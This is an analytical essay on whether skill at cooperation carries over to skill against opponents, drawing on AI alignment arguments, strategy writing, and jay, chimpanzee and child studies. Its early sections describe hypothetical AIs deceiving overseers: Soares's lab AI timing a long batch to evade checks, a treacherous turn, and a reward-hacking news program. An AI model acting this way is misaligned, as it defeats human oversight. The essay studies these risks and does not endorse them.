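# Whether cooperative and adversarial competence share a common cognitive core

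## Two answers to the question

Moving a company's records to new servers may take skill at working with others or skill at defeating someone who resists. Ordinarily, an engineer plans the move with her colleagues. She works out which systems depend on which, puts the steps in order, asks the accounts team which week suits them, and learns from the database administrator that step four will break the payroll. Suppose instead that her colleagues have decided against the move and she means to carry it out anyway. The servers and dependencies are the same, but now the administrator keeps quiet about the payroll or gives her a wrong date. Once somebody spots an odd copying job in the logs, her colleagues change the passwords and start watching her account. An AI system could take the engineer's place in either version.

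Cooperative competence is the ability to reach goals with others who want the agent to succeed, or at least do not resist it. Adversarial competence is the ability to reach goals when others try to stop the agent. The two may share a common core of general abilities (world modelling, planning, understanding other minds) that produces both. The question has some urgency for AI because the answer would help predict whether a system trained only on tasks its developers approve of could defeat people who try to stop it.

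The parts of adversarial competence differ a good deal in how much they resemble ordinary teamwork. Planning carries over most clearly, since the engineer needs her list of dependencies in either version. Modelling the opponent draws on theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and can see, and to predict their actions from it. Colleagues do this with one another all day, but an opponent exploits a wrong guess instead of correcting it. Teamwork gives only a little practice in concealment (keeping an opponent from learning one's goals, knowledge or actions), through surprise parties and confidential files. Counter-adaptation is changing one's behaviour again after an opponent has adapted to it. If the engineer finds new passwords, she needs a second plan, and her colleagues will respond to that one too. Resisting exploitation is a separate skill from concealment, since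 many fluent liars are easy to fool. The engineer needs it to avoid being misled by the wrong date, for instance.

A fixed defence, such as a locked door, does not change in response to the attacker. It is much less demanding than an opponent who responds, because the attacker does not have to adapt to new countermeasures and can often try again as many times as she likes. A surprising amount of the argument on both sides concerns fixed defences.

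### What "common core" can mean

The claim that cooperative and adversarial competence share a common cognitive core can mean three things. The first is that both need the same general abilities. The second is that those abilities suffice for both, so an agent with enough of them can defeat opponents without having met one before. The third is that those abilities speed up learning, so a capable agent may fail against its first opponents but will quickly learn what it was missing.

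To distinguish the two answers, let *g* be the general ability an agent has acquired without opposition, *k* the number of encounters it has had with opponents who really resist, and *S*(*g*, *k*) its success rate against the next such opponent.

- Shared need: when *g* is very low, *S*(*g*, *k*) stays low whatever *k* is (as long as the encounters do not themselves raise *g*).
- Sufficiency: *S*(*g*, 0) is high once *g* is high.
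- Head start: the *k* that an agent needs in order to reach a given success rate shrinks as *g* grows, even if *S*(*g*, 0) is close to zero.

Everyone in this debate seems to agree that cooperative and adversarial tasks require some of the same abilities. A safecracker has to understand safes, and a general needs troops who can read a map. The dispute is over whether these shared abilities are sufficient for competence at both kinds of task, and how large a head start training on one gives on the other. Both are questions about transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. A head start matters more when an agent has few chances to learn from failure. A chess player may lose little by being defeated ten times while learning, but an agent whose opponents switch it off after its first attempt cannot learn by trying again, unless it can practise where they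 are not watching.

### Soares's argument from general problem-solving

The fullest argument that general ability brings adversarial ability with it is "deep deceptiveness", made in 2023 by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Soares was responding to researchers he had met at large AI companies who hoped that developers could simply train an AI not to deceive.

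When human operators check an AI's work, whether deceiving them would further the AI's goal depends on what they would veto, how closely they look and when they stop watching, not on whether the AI has any taste for deceit. An AI gets better at hard problems by improving its stock of general moves, such as simplifying a proposal and looking for the flaw, or restating a stubborn problem in another form and solving it there. Each move is harmless and was learned because it helped with honest work. But an AI that is good at recombining these moves is also good at finding and exploiting useful facts, including the fact that deception would further its goal. Sooner or later, some combination of harmless moves produces a deceptive plan, although nobody trained the AI to deceive. Developers can train away explicit thoughts of fooling the operators with little harm to the AI's abilities, but training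 away the habit of looking at a problem from another angle would ruin the AI for the work they built it to do.

Soares illustrates this with an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it so hard against deception that internal mechanisms cut off any thought that begins to look deceptive. The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions for the laboratory, checks the plan for flaws, and finds that very long instructions have led to delays that grow faster than their length. This happens because people read the instructions before approving them, but the mechanisms stop the AI from pursuing that thought. The developers also left the occasions when operators rejected a batch out of its training, so it puts the chance that a long batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years at more than 1 percent. A supervising process detects only that a line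 of work keeps stalling. It applies a remedy similar to ones that have worked before, translating the problem into an abstract graph and searching for a route to the goal. The operators are now nodes, and the weights on the edges encode how carefully each of them checks. The resulting plan is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long batch after a dozen or so much smaller ones. The mechanisms against deception do not interrupt this, because they have never had to work on graphs.

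The story is fanciful, as Soares says himself, but the argument doesn't depend on its details. It seems right that *finding* a deceptive strategy takes no training in deception, because a good enough search will find such a strategy if one exists.

 

Put plainly, an AI can arrive at a deceptive plan by the same search that finds it an efficient enzyme.

The story stops before the AI carries out its plan, and the operators never respond. They check less on one weekday and won't change that habit, so they are a fixed defence that the AI has to beat only once. If one of them wonders why a dozen trivial requests came in that morning, the AI needs an innocent explanation, a guess about what she suspects, and a next move. Soares gives it none of these. Two of his details even point the other way. The AI's picture of its operators is badly wrong (a 200-year delay) because it doesn't remember them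 ever stopping it. And it had honed the search methods that rescue it partly on strategy games, which usually have opponents.

A defender of Soares can answer that execution is one more problem to solve. How an operator would react to a dozen small requests is also a fact about the world, and a sufficiently general problem-solver will work it out. This is a fair answer when the facts are recorded or can be inferred. But the operator's reaction depends on what she already suspects and on what she thinks the AI knows about her suspicions, and there may be no evidence about either until the AI makes a move. So the argument gives good support to the claim that general problem-solving ability is enough to find strategies and beat fixed defences, but it leaves open whether that ability is enough against opponents who respond.

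### Schneier, Luttwak and the case for experience

People who deal with opponents for a living tend to doubt that adversarial skill comes automatically with cooperative skill. In *The Security Mindset*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) contrasted engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. When a friend opened an ant farm and found a card to send off for the ants, the friend was surprised that ants come by post, but Schneier was struck that the company would post live ants to anyone he named. Schneier also described a student on a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach this outlook. She got her car back from a dealership by giving only her surname, and wrote about it as a way to steal a car.

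Schneier thinks it is far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than the security mindset. If he is right, general ability and knowledge of a field are not enough to make a person good at adversarial thinking. The designers of voting machines and medical devices had both and still built systems that an attacker could defeat. But his evidence consists of anecdotes and his impression from experience, and he offers his view of how much of the mindset is innate as speculation. His claim that the mindset is hard to teach also fits poorly with his closing advice that anyone can exercise it just by trying to see the world as an attacker would. If trying is enough, the engineers already had the ability but lacked the habit. The *Security Mindset* page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, similarly defines the term as a "predisposition".

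Several of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, gave what looks like the right answer. Engineers study unintelligent failure, such as too much sideways force on a building or lightning on a power line, while security professionals study failure that an intelligent adversary has arranged. Lightning does not go looking for the weakest pylon. (The programmer Emmett Shear added that he does both jobs at his own company but cannot do both on the same day, which sounds more like two modes of one ability than like two abilities.)

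Even so, the dealership does not react to the student. The strategist Edward Luttwak makes reaction the subject of *Strategy*, and his best-known example is a choice between two roads. One is broad and paved, the other narrow, roundabout and unpaved. In peacetime the paved road is the obvious choice. In war the unpaved road may be better, because the enemy expects an advance along the paved one and guards it. Luttwak grants that a well-trained force finds each element of war simple, such as moving from place to place or firing weapons as it has in drills. The difficulty comes from a live enemy who is working to undo all of it. Surprise matters to Luttwak because it suspends the enemy's reaction for a while, and against an enemy who does not react, war becomes "mere administration". That phrase is a clear statement of the gap between the two competences.

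Luttwak argues that concealment also weakens the cooperation a plan depends on. In April 1980, American forces tried to rescue diplomats held captive in Iran. Security was so strict that the army, air force and marine units never rehearsed together. They first met in the desert, with different procedures and an unclear chain of command. The raid failed, and people died. Secrecy may take away what makes an agent excellent at open teamwork, such as rehearsal, outside advice and early correction.

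In a talk that shares its title with the book *Strategy*, Luttwak (2002) said that a firm with a good product can keep doing the same thing on a larger scale, but a winning army that does so will eventually collapse, because its victories alarm neutral countries and bring its enemies new allies. The magazine *Hungarian Conservative* quotes his remark that the engineer's "quest for optimality" often fails in strategy, since a rougher solution that arrives sooner gives the enemy less warning. It also reports his view that armies learn more from defeat than from victory, as in 1941, when the Red Army learned from its mistakes while the advancing Germans did not.

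Only this last point bears directly on experience. The rest shows that a reaction changes which plan is good, and an agent might be able to calculate that. Steven Postrel, who taught business strategy, raised this objection in *The Paradoxes of War*, his review of Luttwak's book for Reason. He wrote that if each general guesses at the other's plan and assigns probabilities to the options, the reversals settle into an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would change even after learning the other's.

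Luttwak's paradox can be derived with simple algebra and no battlefield experience, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, the choice of road is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker scores 1 for an unguarded good road, 0.6 for an unguarded bad road (because of wear and delay) and 0 for a guarded one. The defender can guard only one road, and guards the good one with probability *q*. The attacker then expects 1 − *q* from the good road and 0.6*q* from the bad one. These are equal at *q* = 0.625, where each road is worth 0.375. Making the defender's two options equal in the same way requires the attacker to take the good road with probability 0.375 and the bad one with probability 0.625. The attacker should therefore prefer the worse road, and take it even more often if it gets worse still, because the defender will then guard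 the good road more heavily.

What the algebra cannot supply is knowledge of a particular opponent. Mixing the roads in those proportions secures 0.375 whatever the defender does, and never more. Against a defender who always guards the good road, an attacker who knows it can take the bad road every time and collect 0.6. Let the defender notice that habit, and the attacker's score falls to 0. Modelling, counter-adaptation and resisting exploitation all live in the space between those numbers. Real contests also do not come with a list of roads and payoffs, and drawing up the list is much of what Schneier's professionals do. (Postrel pointed out as well that business is full of Luttwak's paradoxes, for instance when firms try to deter rivals from entering a market. An agent may therefore meet some real opposition in perfectly respectable work.)

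Antulio Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a monograph from the US Army War College, denies that war has a separate logic, arguing that accepting a risk or making a sacrifice to gain an advantage is ordinary reasoning. He also doubts that opponents adapt as readily as strategists suppose. Many armed groups used guerrilla methods before the United States showed its conventional strength in the Gulf War of 1990–91, and they have kept using them because of their traditions and organisation. In 1940 the Allies failed to attack German supply columns stuck in traffic jams in the Ardennes. An opponent that adapts so little is close to a fixed defence, and general competence may well be enough to beat it. But Echevarria's evidence mostly concerns wholesale moves from one kind of warfare to another. He describes faster adjustment within a given method, including reports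 that Shia groups in Iraq refined roadside bombs and ambushes and shared the results with Hezbollah and Iran's Quds Force, which used them to train others. Experience clearly helped in that case, though some of the people who used it had learned it from others.

Writers on AI alignment have seldom argued from this that an AI raised on approved work would lack practice at defeating real opposition. The closest they have come is a dispute over the "treacherous turn". LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* describes a weak AI that appears friendly so that its programmers will leave it alone, then stops pretending once it is strong enough to resist them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in 2016 that an AI with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like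 Value Systems* makes the companion claim that an AI which people teach interactively, as its intelligence grows towards the human level, will probably adopt their values in earnest. Goertzel's point concerns the effort of keeping up a deception. Others added that an AI's first lies will be clumsy, and its overseers will catch them.

The usual answer is that there need be no first lie. Suppose a program selects news stories and earns a reward whenever a reader labels a story unbiased. Readers are biased themselves, so the program is rewarded for stories that *seem* fair to them. It may by chance put one blatantly slanted story among twenty others, which makes the twenty look balanced, and then refine this trick on an enormous number of readers. On this view, misleading people does take practice, but approved work can provide it. In the notation above, developers may think they are raising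 only *g* when they are also raising *k*.

### Ability and disposition

When a reader asked Schneier about the similarity between the security mindset and the criminal mindset, he replied that the two are deeply alike and that the difference lies in how a person acts on them. They share an ability but differ in disposition, which is what an agent tends to do rather than what it can do. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends a general version of this view for artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

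An agent's failure to deceive is therefore weak evidence that it cannot. It may have seen the chance and declined, as an AI trained to refuse might, or it may have missed a chance it could have used if someone had pointed it out. Soares's laboratory AI would have passed any inspection for deceptive thoughts an hour before it translated its problem into a graph, even though all the components of the deception were already in place. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer the ability from the disposition. A small boy who denies eating the chocolate that is all over his face is disposed to deceive but not able to.

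Experimenters can partly separate inability to deceive from unwillingness by telling the agent to deceive and rewarding it for success. If its score jumps as soon as it gets the instruction, it already had the ability. If the score stays low despite a clear incentive and visible effort, inability is the better explanation, though an agent that is very good at concealment could be hiding its ability. The distinction also weakens one conclusion people draw from Soares. Some of his critics answered that an AI that sincerely wanted to be open with its operators would use its ingenuity to notice and avoid deceptive plans. They may be right, but such an AI would be no less able to deceive.

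### What each answer predicts

If general ability is enough, success against opponents should appear without any history of facing them. If competing also requires experience with opponents, success should appear only after such a history, and only in situations similar to it. The predictions for seven cases, from birds to recent AI systems, are roughly as follows.

| Case | If general ability suffices | If opposition needs its own experience |
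|---|---|---|
| Scrub-jays that hide food | Jays that have never stolen protect their food as well as thieves do | Only jays that have stolen protect it |
| Chimpanzees and young children | They read other minds equally well in helpers and in rivals | Skill in one setting is a poor guide to the other |
| Game programs that learn by self-play (playing against, or with, copies of themselves) | Strong programs cope with unfamiliar partners and opponents alike | Strength stays tied to the kind of player they met in training |
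| Language models in cooperative and deceptive roles | The same models come out on top in both | The rankings come apart |
| Language models trained on games | Training on common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward, improves play in zero-sum games | Gains stay within the kind of game |
| A language model that runs a shop | A model that stocks and prices well also holds out against customers who try to trick it | It handles the routine and gives way to the tricksters |
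| Models that write software | Skill at attacking networks rises with skill at programming | It lags behind, most of all where defenders respond |

The head-start claim predicts that agents will fail at first and then improve, with more capable agents improving faster. A single score cannot show this. Testing the claim requires repeated encounters with the same kind of opponent and an estimate of how many such encounters the agent had before the test. An experimenter knows that number for a hand-raised jay, but it is much harder to say what would count as no prior experience for a language model trained on thousands of accounts of fraud and war.

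## Scrub-jays that guard food only after stealing

Western scrub-jays (now often called California scrub-jays) bury spare food and dig it up later. They also remember where they have seen other jays bury food, and steal it. If another jay watches it hide food, a jay can wait until it is alone and then move the food somewhere new, which is a simple form of concealment. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported that jays do this only if they have stolen food themselves. This seems to be strong evidence that adversarial skill requires adversarial experience.

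### The experiment

Emery and Clayton used 21 hand-raised adult jays, all with the same practice at hiding and recovering food. After a night without food, a jay had 15 minutes with a bowl of 50 wax worms and an ice-cube tray full of sand to bury them in. On some trials a second jay watched from the next cage, and on others a towel blocked its view. Three hours later the first jay got its tray back, along with a new one, and had ten minutes alone with them. It could eat the worms it dug up or bury them again in either tray.

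The birds fell into three groups of seven, based on what they had done in an earlier study of learning by observation. The first group had watched another jay hide food and had then stolen it. The second had watched but never had the chance to steal. The third had heard a jay hiding food without seeing it, and had then stolen from its tray. Emery and Clayton compared how each bird behaved after hiding food in view and after hiding it in private, so each test used seven matched pairs. They ran the series twice with the first group, first at Davis in California and about six months later in Cambridge.

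| Earlier experience | Worms moved after hiding in view | Worms moved after hiding in private | Share of recovered worms moved (in view / in private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole (Davis) | 2.19 | 0.57 | 0.44 / 0.06 |
| Watched and stole (Cambridge) | 2.74 | 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| Only watched | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.06 |
| Only stole | 2.09 | 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.09 |

Both groups of thieves moved several times as many worms when another bird had watched them hide the food as when they had hidden it in private, and they mostly chose new places for it. The birds that had watched but never stolen moved very few worms in either condition.

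Both groups that moved their worms had stolen before. Watching cannot be the decisive experience, because the birds that had only watched did not move theirs despite plenty of watching (they also served as the onlookers in these trials), and the birds that had only stolen moved theirs without it, at least in the laboratory. The birds that had never stolen were no worse at hiding and finding worms. With an onlooker present, they buried 6.4 worms on average, against 5.5 for the birds that had only stolen, and they later needed 2.3 looks to find the first one, against 2.6. Stealing also does not seem to make jays rebury food in general, since the thieves seldom reburied the worms they dug up if they had hidden them in private.

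Emery and Clayton tested whether seeing an onlooker left thieves generally alarmed for hours, so that they moved any food they found. They had the birds that had watched and stolen fill two trays in quick succession, one in view of an onlooker and one in private, in both orders. Three hours later the birds got both trays back at once, with a new tray beside them. They moved an average of 2.00 worms from the tray they had filled in view and 0.14 from the other, so their response depended on the particular tray rather than on a general state of alarm.

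The contrast between the groups is less firm than it looks in the table. Emery and Clayton tested each group separately, found a significant difference among the thieves and none among the birds that had only watched, and based their conclusion on that. But failing to find a difference in seven birds is weak evidence that there is none. The test statistic for that group (*Z* = 1.60) corresponds to three birds that moved more worms after hiding them in view and four that showed no difference. With only three birds showing a difference, the test could not have reached significance.

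A direct comparison of the groups is better, and the means and standard errors allow a rough one. After hiding worms in view of another bird, the birds that had only stolen moved a larger share of their worms than the birds that had only watched. The difference was 0.34, about three and a half times its standard error. For the number of worms moved, the difference was only about twice its standard error. The groups probably did differ, but the comparison covers just fourteen birds, in groups already formed for another study.

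### What stealing may have taught them

If the difference is real, it fits the second answer well. All three groups could hide food, remember where it was and recover it, and presumably had much the same general ability *g*. The protective tactic appeared almost only in groups with some experience of opposition (*k* above zero).

The experiment shows whether a jay takes the precaution, but not whether the precaution would have defeated a thief, because the onlooker never got a chance to raid the trays afterwards. The onlooker also had no opportunity to change its methods, so the experiment didn't test counter-adaptation. Finally, the claim that general ability suffices applies to agents with a lot of it, so someone who holds that view can accept every number in the table and reply that a jay just isn't clever enough to work out the danger for itself.

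The same result can also be read as supporting a common core. The thieves had little experience, and they gained it by stealing food rather than guarding it. They had taken food from trays in one earlier study, with no owner there to resist them. A reward for stealing should teach a jay to steal, but it is much less obvious why it should teach a jay to move its own worms hours after a bird in the next cage saw where they were. Clayton, Dally and Emery (2007), in *Social cognition by food-caching corvids. The western scrub-jay as a natural psychologist*, describe the experienced jays as moving the food that potential thieves have seen, once those birds have left. The process behind this is usually called "experience projection", in which the jay draws on its own past as a thief to anticipate what the onlooker will do.

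On that account, the jay has at least some elements of theory of mind and applies what it learned as a thief to guarding its own food. If so, most of the competence was in place before the first theft, and a little experience brought it out. This is the head-start claim, and the jays' behavior fits it rather better than either extreme position. But that fit depends on the jays having transferred an understanding of thieves, and other explanations credit them with less understanding.

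### The stress model

van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, built a simulated jay that moves its food without representing what any other bird knows or wants. It stores a memory of each place where it has buried or dug up a worm. The memory fades with time and grows stronger with repetition. An onlooker causes stress, and stress makes the simulated jay bury more. Each time it buries a worm in front of an onlooker, there is therefore a fair chance (0.6 in the first experiment they simulated) that it digs the worm straight up and buries it somewhere else.

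The rest of the behaviour results from confusion, because the simulated jay remembers many more hiding places than it has worms by the time it gets its tray back. It digs in places that are now empty, and each failure adds to its stress. Once enough of its attempts in a tray have failed, it reburies the worms it finds there.

Groups of seven simulated birds reproduced the main results from 2001. They moved more worms after hiding them in view of another bird, and they picked out the right tray when both trays were returned together, although they had no memory of being watched. Van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned the model to match real jays, which makes the agreement less impressive. Still, with the same settings for memory and stress, the model also reproduced an experiment in which jays moved more food after a dominant bird had watched them than after a subordinate one had.

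The simulated birds have no history of stealing or not stealing, so the model does not produce the effect that matters most here. Van der Vaart and colleagues explain that effect with an extra assumption. A bird in the next cage cannot reach a jay's worms, so the jay normally has no reason to fear it. But a jay that has stolen in the laboratory has learned that trays can be moved from one cage to another, and perhaps only such a jay finds it stressful to be watched by a neighbour.

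If this suggestion is right, the jays are weaker evidence for either answer. Stealing would have taught the birds a fact about the laboratory that they could have learned without stealing. The birds that had only watched would have had enough skill and insight into other minds, but no reason they knew of to move their worms. An experimenter could test this by putting neighbours' empty trays into the cages of jays that have never stolen and seeing whether they begin to guard their own food.

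In *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, Thom and Clayton (2013) tested the stress model with eight jays. In their first experiment, each bird filled a single tray in two sessions, one in view of its cage partner and one in private, and the experimenters marked the peanut halves to tell the two sets apart. When the birds were alone later in the day, they retrieved a larger proportion of the peanuts they had hidden in view (*p* = 0.031, one-tailed) and reburied more of them. This is hard to explain with the stress model, because stress that builds up over a whole tray would not lead a bird to pick out some peanuts and leave others that are just as close.

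The second experiment tested the claim that any stress makes jays bury more. Each bird hid peanuts, nearly 14 on average, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. The bird then got the emptied tray back with 40 fresh peanuts. In a comparison trial, it got a tray in which it had never hidden anything, so finding nothing there would not be a surprise. The birds noticed the theft, since they put a smaller proportion of the fresh peanuts into the robbed tray, but they did not bury more peanuts overall (*p* = 0.73).

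These results are strong evidence against the stress model, but they do not rule it out. The birds in the second experiment were burying new food, not moving old food, so the argument relies on the model's assumption that the two are the same behaviour. Thom and Clayton also did not count how often the birds moved food during the first session, which is when the chain of confusion in the model begins. More importantly here, they did not vary whether the jays had ever stolen. The suggestion about travelling trays also remains possible even if the stress model is wrong, because a former thief may know that its neighbour could end up with its tray, whether it responds with panic or with foresight.

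### Replications

Other work has confirmed that scrub-jays move food more if another jay watched them hide it, as in Thom and Clayton's first experiment. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between jays that have stolen and jays that have not. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) still presents the effect of stealing as established, citing the 2001 experiment.

One later study of scrub-jays failed to find even the basic effect, but it was a weak test. Brecht, Ostojić and colleagues (2018), in *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays*, replaced the live onlooker with a film of one. Eight birds reburied a median of 44 percent of their food after a film of a jay, 37 percent after a film of an empty cage and 42 percent after a film of a swinging rope. The experiment had no comparison condition with a live onlooker, and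 the filmed jay did not react to the bird being tested. Brecht and colleagues suggest that the birds may not have seen the filmed jay as a threat.

The more worrying failures concern Eurasian jays, a different species. Two earlier studies had found that when a rival is watching, these birds prefer to hide food behind an opaque barrier and prefer to hide the kind of food that the rival has already eaten its fill of. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) tested whether the birds could use both kinds of information together, but found neither effect. They then ran three more experiments based on the original designs and found no significant effects. In the closest repetition, the jays put a median of 50 percent of their hidden food behind the opaque barrier with a rival present and 44 percent without one. Across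 all five experiments, four of the seven tests gave results in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

These results do not test the thief effect directly, because Amodio and colleagues studied where jays hide food and which food they hide, not whether they move it later, and did not compare jays that had stolen with jays that had not. Their samples were also small, with seven birds in most tests, and the jays were about five years older than in the original studies. However, the failed replications came from Clayton's own laboratory and used many of the same birds, and Amodio and colleagues think the earlier work probably overestimated its effects. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, identify small samples and unpublished negative results as problems across the field. The 2001 experiment deserves the same caution, because it had seven birds in a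 group and its central comparison has not been repeated.

Male Eurasian jays feed their mates and adjust what they offer to what the female has recently eaten. Amodio and colleagues note that later studies have found this repeatedly in the same males. Jays therefore appear to use a cue about what another bird wants quite reliably with a partner but unreliably, if at all, with a rival, as one would expect if competence with partners does not carry over to opponents.

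Amodio and colleagues suggest instead that the birds' motives differ. A male always has good reason to please his mate. But the onlookers in these experiments never got at the food, and the jays kept finding it intact when they came back, so they may have learned that onlookers are harmless. Some of them also carried nuts away after the test to hide in the home aviary, which suggests they had somewhere better to put them. Experience would then have made the birds less inclined to guard food without making them less able to. Negative results cannot show whether a jay is unable to protect its food or no longer bothers, and this also applies to the seven birds in the 2001 study that had watched but never stolen.

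## Understanding other minds in chimpanzees and young children

Eurasian jays seem to read their mates more reliably than their rivals. Chimpanzees show the opposite pattern, and human children start out a little like chimpanzees and then change. Two hypotheses about the evolution of intelligence may explain these differences.

In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primate intelligence evolved mainly through competition within the group. An animal gains by outwitting companions who are trying to outwit it, and its clever offspring then face clever rivals, which leads to an arms race. This is usually called the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Cooperation and human cognition*, accept it for primates in general but not as an explanation of what sets humans apart. They follow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that teaching, conversation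 and joint work shape children's thinking. Their Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis is that cooperation produced the skills behind human technology, institutions and symbol systems.

Moll and Tomasello expect other apes to understand what a rival sees and wants but fail to understand when someone is simply helping. Only humans should be good at both. In their view, all primates share one set of abilities, and humans have a further set that competition alone would not have produced. If theory of mind instead grew out of rivalry but is now a general ability, an ape that understands its rivals well should also understand a helper well.

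Neither history can settle how a living mind works, since an ability that evolved for one purpose often serves another, as when people use their fingers to play the piano. Evolution also differs from practice within one lifetime. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* also objects that monkeys and apes live in groups largely for protection against predators, so their societies already rest on cooperation. Experimenters can still look for the gap directly.

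### Chimpanzees with helpers and with rivals

In the object choice task, an experimenter hides food in one of several containers and gives the animal a hint, such as pointing at the right one. Chimpanzees are surprisingly bad at this. In one experiment that Moll and Tomasello describe, a person looked steadily at the container with the food, and none of the six chimpanzees used the hint. Yet in other situations, chimpanzees readily look where a person is looking or pointing.

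In four experiments reported in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, Hare and Tomasello (2004) gave chimpanzees an object choice task and a task of telling locations apart, each in a cooperative and a competitive version. The chimpanzees did better at both tasks when competing. In the object choice task, they failed when a helpful person pointed at the container while looking back and forth between it and them. But when a rival reached for the container and couldn't get to it, the same animals knew where the food was.

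Reaching and pointing look similar, but a reach is easier to interpret. The chimpanzee only has to work out that the rival wants what is in the container, whereas to understand pointing it has to recognize that the person means to tell it something for its own benefit. This difference cannot fully explain why competition helped, because it also helped in the location task, where nobody communicates anything. Some of the improvement probably came from trying harder or paying closer attention.

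Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, made the settings more alike by having a person communicate with the ape in both. Ten chimpanzees and two bonobos chose between two cups, one of which covered a piece of banana. One experimenter established a friendly relationship by letting the ape take food. She then hid the banana, pointed at the right cup, said "Look here" and looked back and forth between the ape and the cup. Another experimenter acted as a rival, sliding food away as the ape approached. She then held out her palm towards the right cup, said "No, don't take this one" in a stern voice, and turned away. Each ape had up to ten trials of each kind. Herrmann and Tomasello also ran a version with toys for 24 children aged 18 months and 24 aged two years.

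| Group | Helpful pointing | Prohibition | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | 56% correct, not significantly above chance (*p* = 0.214) | 69% correct, above chance (*p* < 0.001) | *p* = 0.045 |
| 18-month-olds | Not significantly above chance (*p* = 0.116) | Above chance (*p* = 0.005) | *p* = 0.372 |
| Two-year-olds | Above chance (*p* = 0.001) | Not significantly above chance (*p* = 0.384) | *p* = 0.003 |

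The apes could apparently infer that a person who forbids a cup has put something good under it. The 18-month-olds resemble the apes only loosely, because their scores in the two settings did not differ significantly. The two-year-olds clearly did better with help, but they may well have understood the prohibition. One child touched the forbidden box, said "here", and then opened the other one. Another, in a pilot test, pointed to the right box but would not go near it. These two seem to have known where the toy was but obeyed the prohibition, so their choices reflect disposition rather than ability.

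The apes' individual scores are more informative than their average. With the helpful pointing, nine of the twelve scored exactly 50 percent. Herrmann and Tomasello had planned to put the food on each side equally often, so an ape that always chose the same side would score 50 percent. An ape that guessed independently in each of ten trials would get that score only about a quarter of the time. Most of the apes therefore probably kept choosing one side and ignored the pointing. Two others, Sandra and Frodo, chose correctly in nine trials out of ten.

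### Ability, motive or expectation

Herrmann and Tomasello think apes do not understand gestures made to help or share, but they don't attribute this to a general inability to see what others know. Moll and Tomasello describe experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The subordinate went for pieces that a barrier hid from the dominant, and took account of whether the dominant had just watched the experimenter hide the food. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, found that chimpanzees sometimes also try to conceal things from a human rival. Chimpanzees can evidently represent what another individual sees, at least when that individual is competing with them for food.

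A difference in motivation may explain part of the result. The apes wanted the banana in both settings, but a rival may hold their attention better than a friend does. Herrmann and Tomasello accept this, and the 2004 location task supports it.

Moll and Tomasello put more weight on expectation. Chimpanzees compete with their companions for food all their lives, and none of those companions would point out food it could take for itself, so an ape that sees someone pointing at a cup has no reason to think it can get food there. Expectation might also explain the behavior of three young chimpanzees, raised by humans, who worked with a person to get food out of an apparatus. They coordinated well, but when the person suddenly stopped, none of them tried to get him to resume. In a matching study, every child did so at least once. Moll and Tomasello conclude that the chimpanzees had no shared goal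 with the person, but the chimpanzees may instead not have expected a request to work.

The problem with this explanation is that the apes tested in 2006 had already had dozens of trials with helpful hints and had found out each time where the food was, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn that people help. But an ape that always picks the same side gets food half the time and may never notice that the pointing predicts where the food is. Sandra and Frodo show that some apes can use a pointing finger, although they may have taken it as an order, which is one possible reason why dogs do well at this task. *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* (Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues, 2021) also mentions newer evidence that chimpanzees can track what others see while cooperating.

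It seems somewhat more likely that the apes lacked the expectation and the interest than that they lacked the ability. Either way, skill at reading rivals did not make most of these apes good with helpers. An AI system trained on approved work would need to transfer its skill in the other direction, from helpers to opponents, and experiments on children's lying come closer to testing that.

### Teaching honest three-year-olds to lie

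Three-year-olds are usually very bad at misleading a competitor, but four-year-olds do not have this difficulty. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* reviews research in which a robber asks children which of two containers holds the reward, and three-year-olds typically show him the right one and lose it.

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a better understanding of minds would be enough to get young children to lie. The researchers used a hide-and-seek game to find three-year-olds who consistently failed to lie, and matched them on IQ, theory of mind and executive function (control over one's own attention and impulses). Half of the matched children then had six training sessions, one every other day, with theory-of-mind tasks and stories full of words for mental states. A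 typical theory-of-mind task asks what someone else will expect to find in a sweet tube that actually holds something else. The control children spent their sessions on physical concepts, such as whether pouring water into a taller glass changes how much there is.

The children who had learned about minds began to lie consistently to win the game, and the effect lasted for more than a month. The control children lied significantly less. This is good evidence of transfer, because the training included no opponent and no lessons in deception. In the notation used earlier, raising *g* improved *S*(*g*, *k*).

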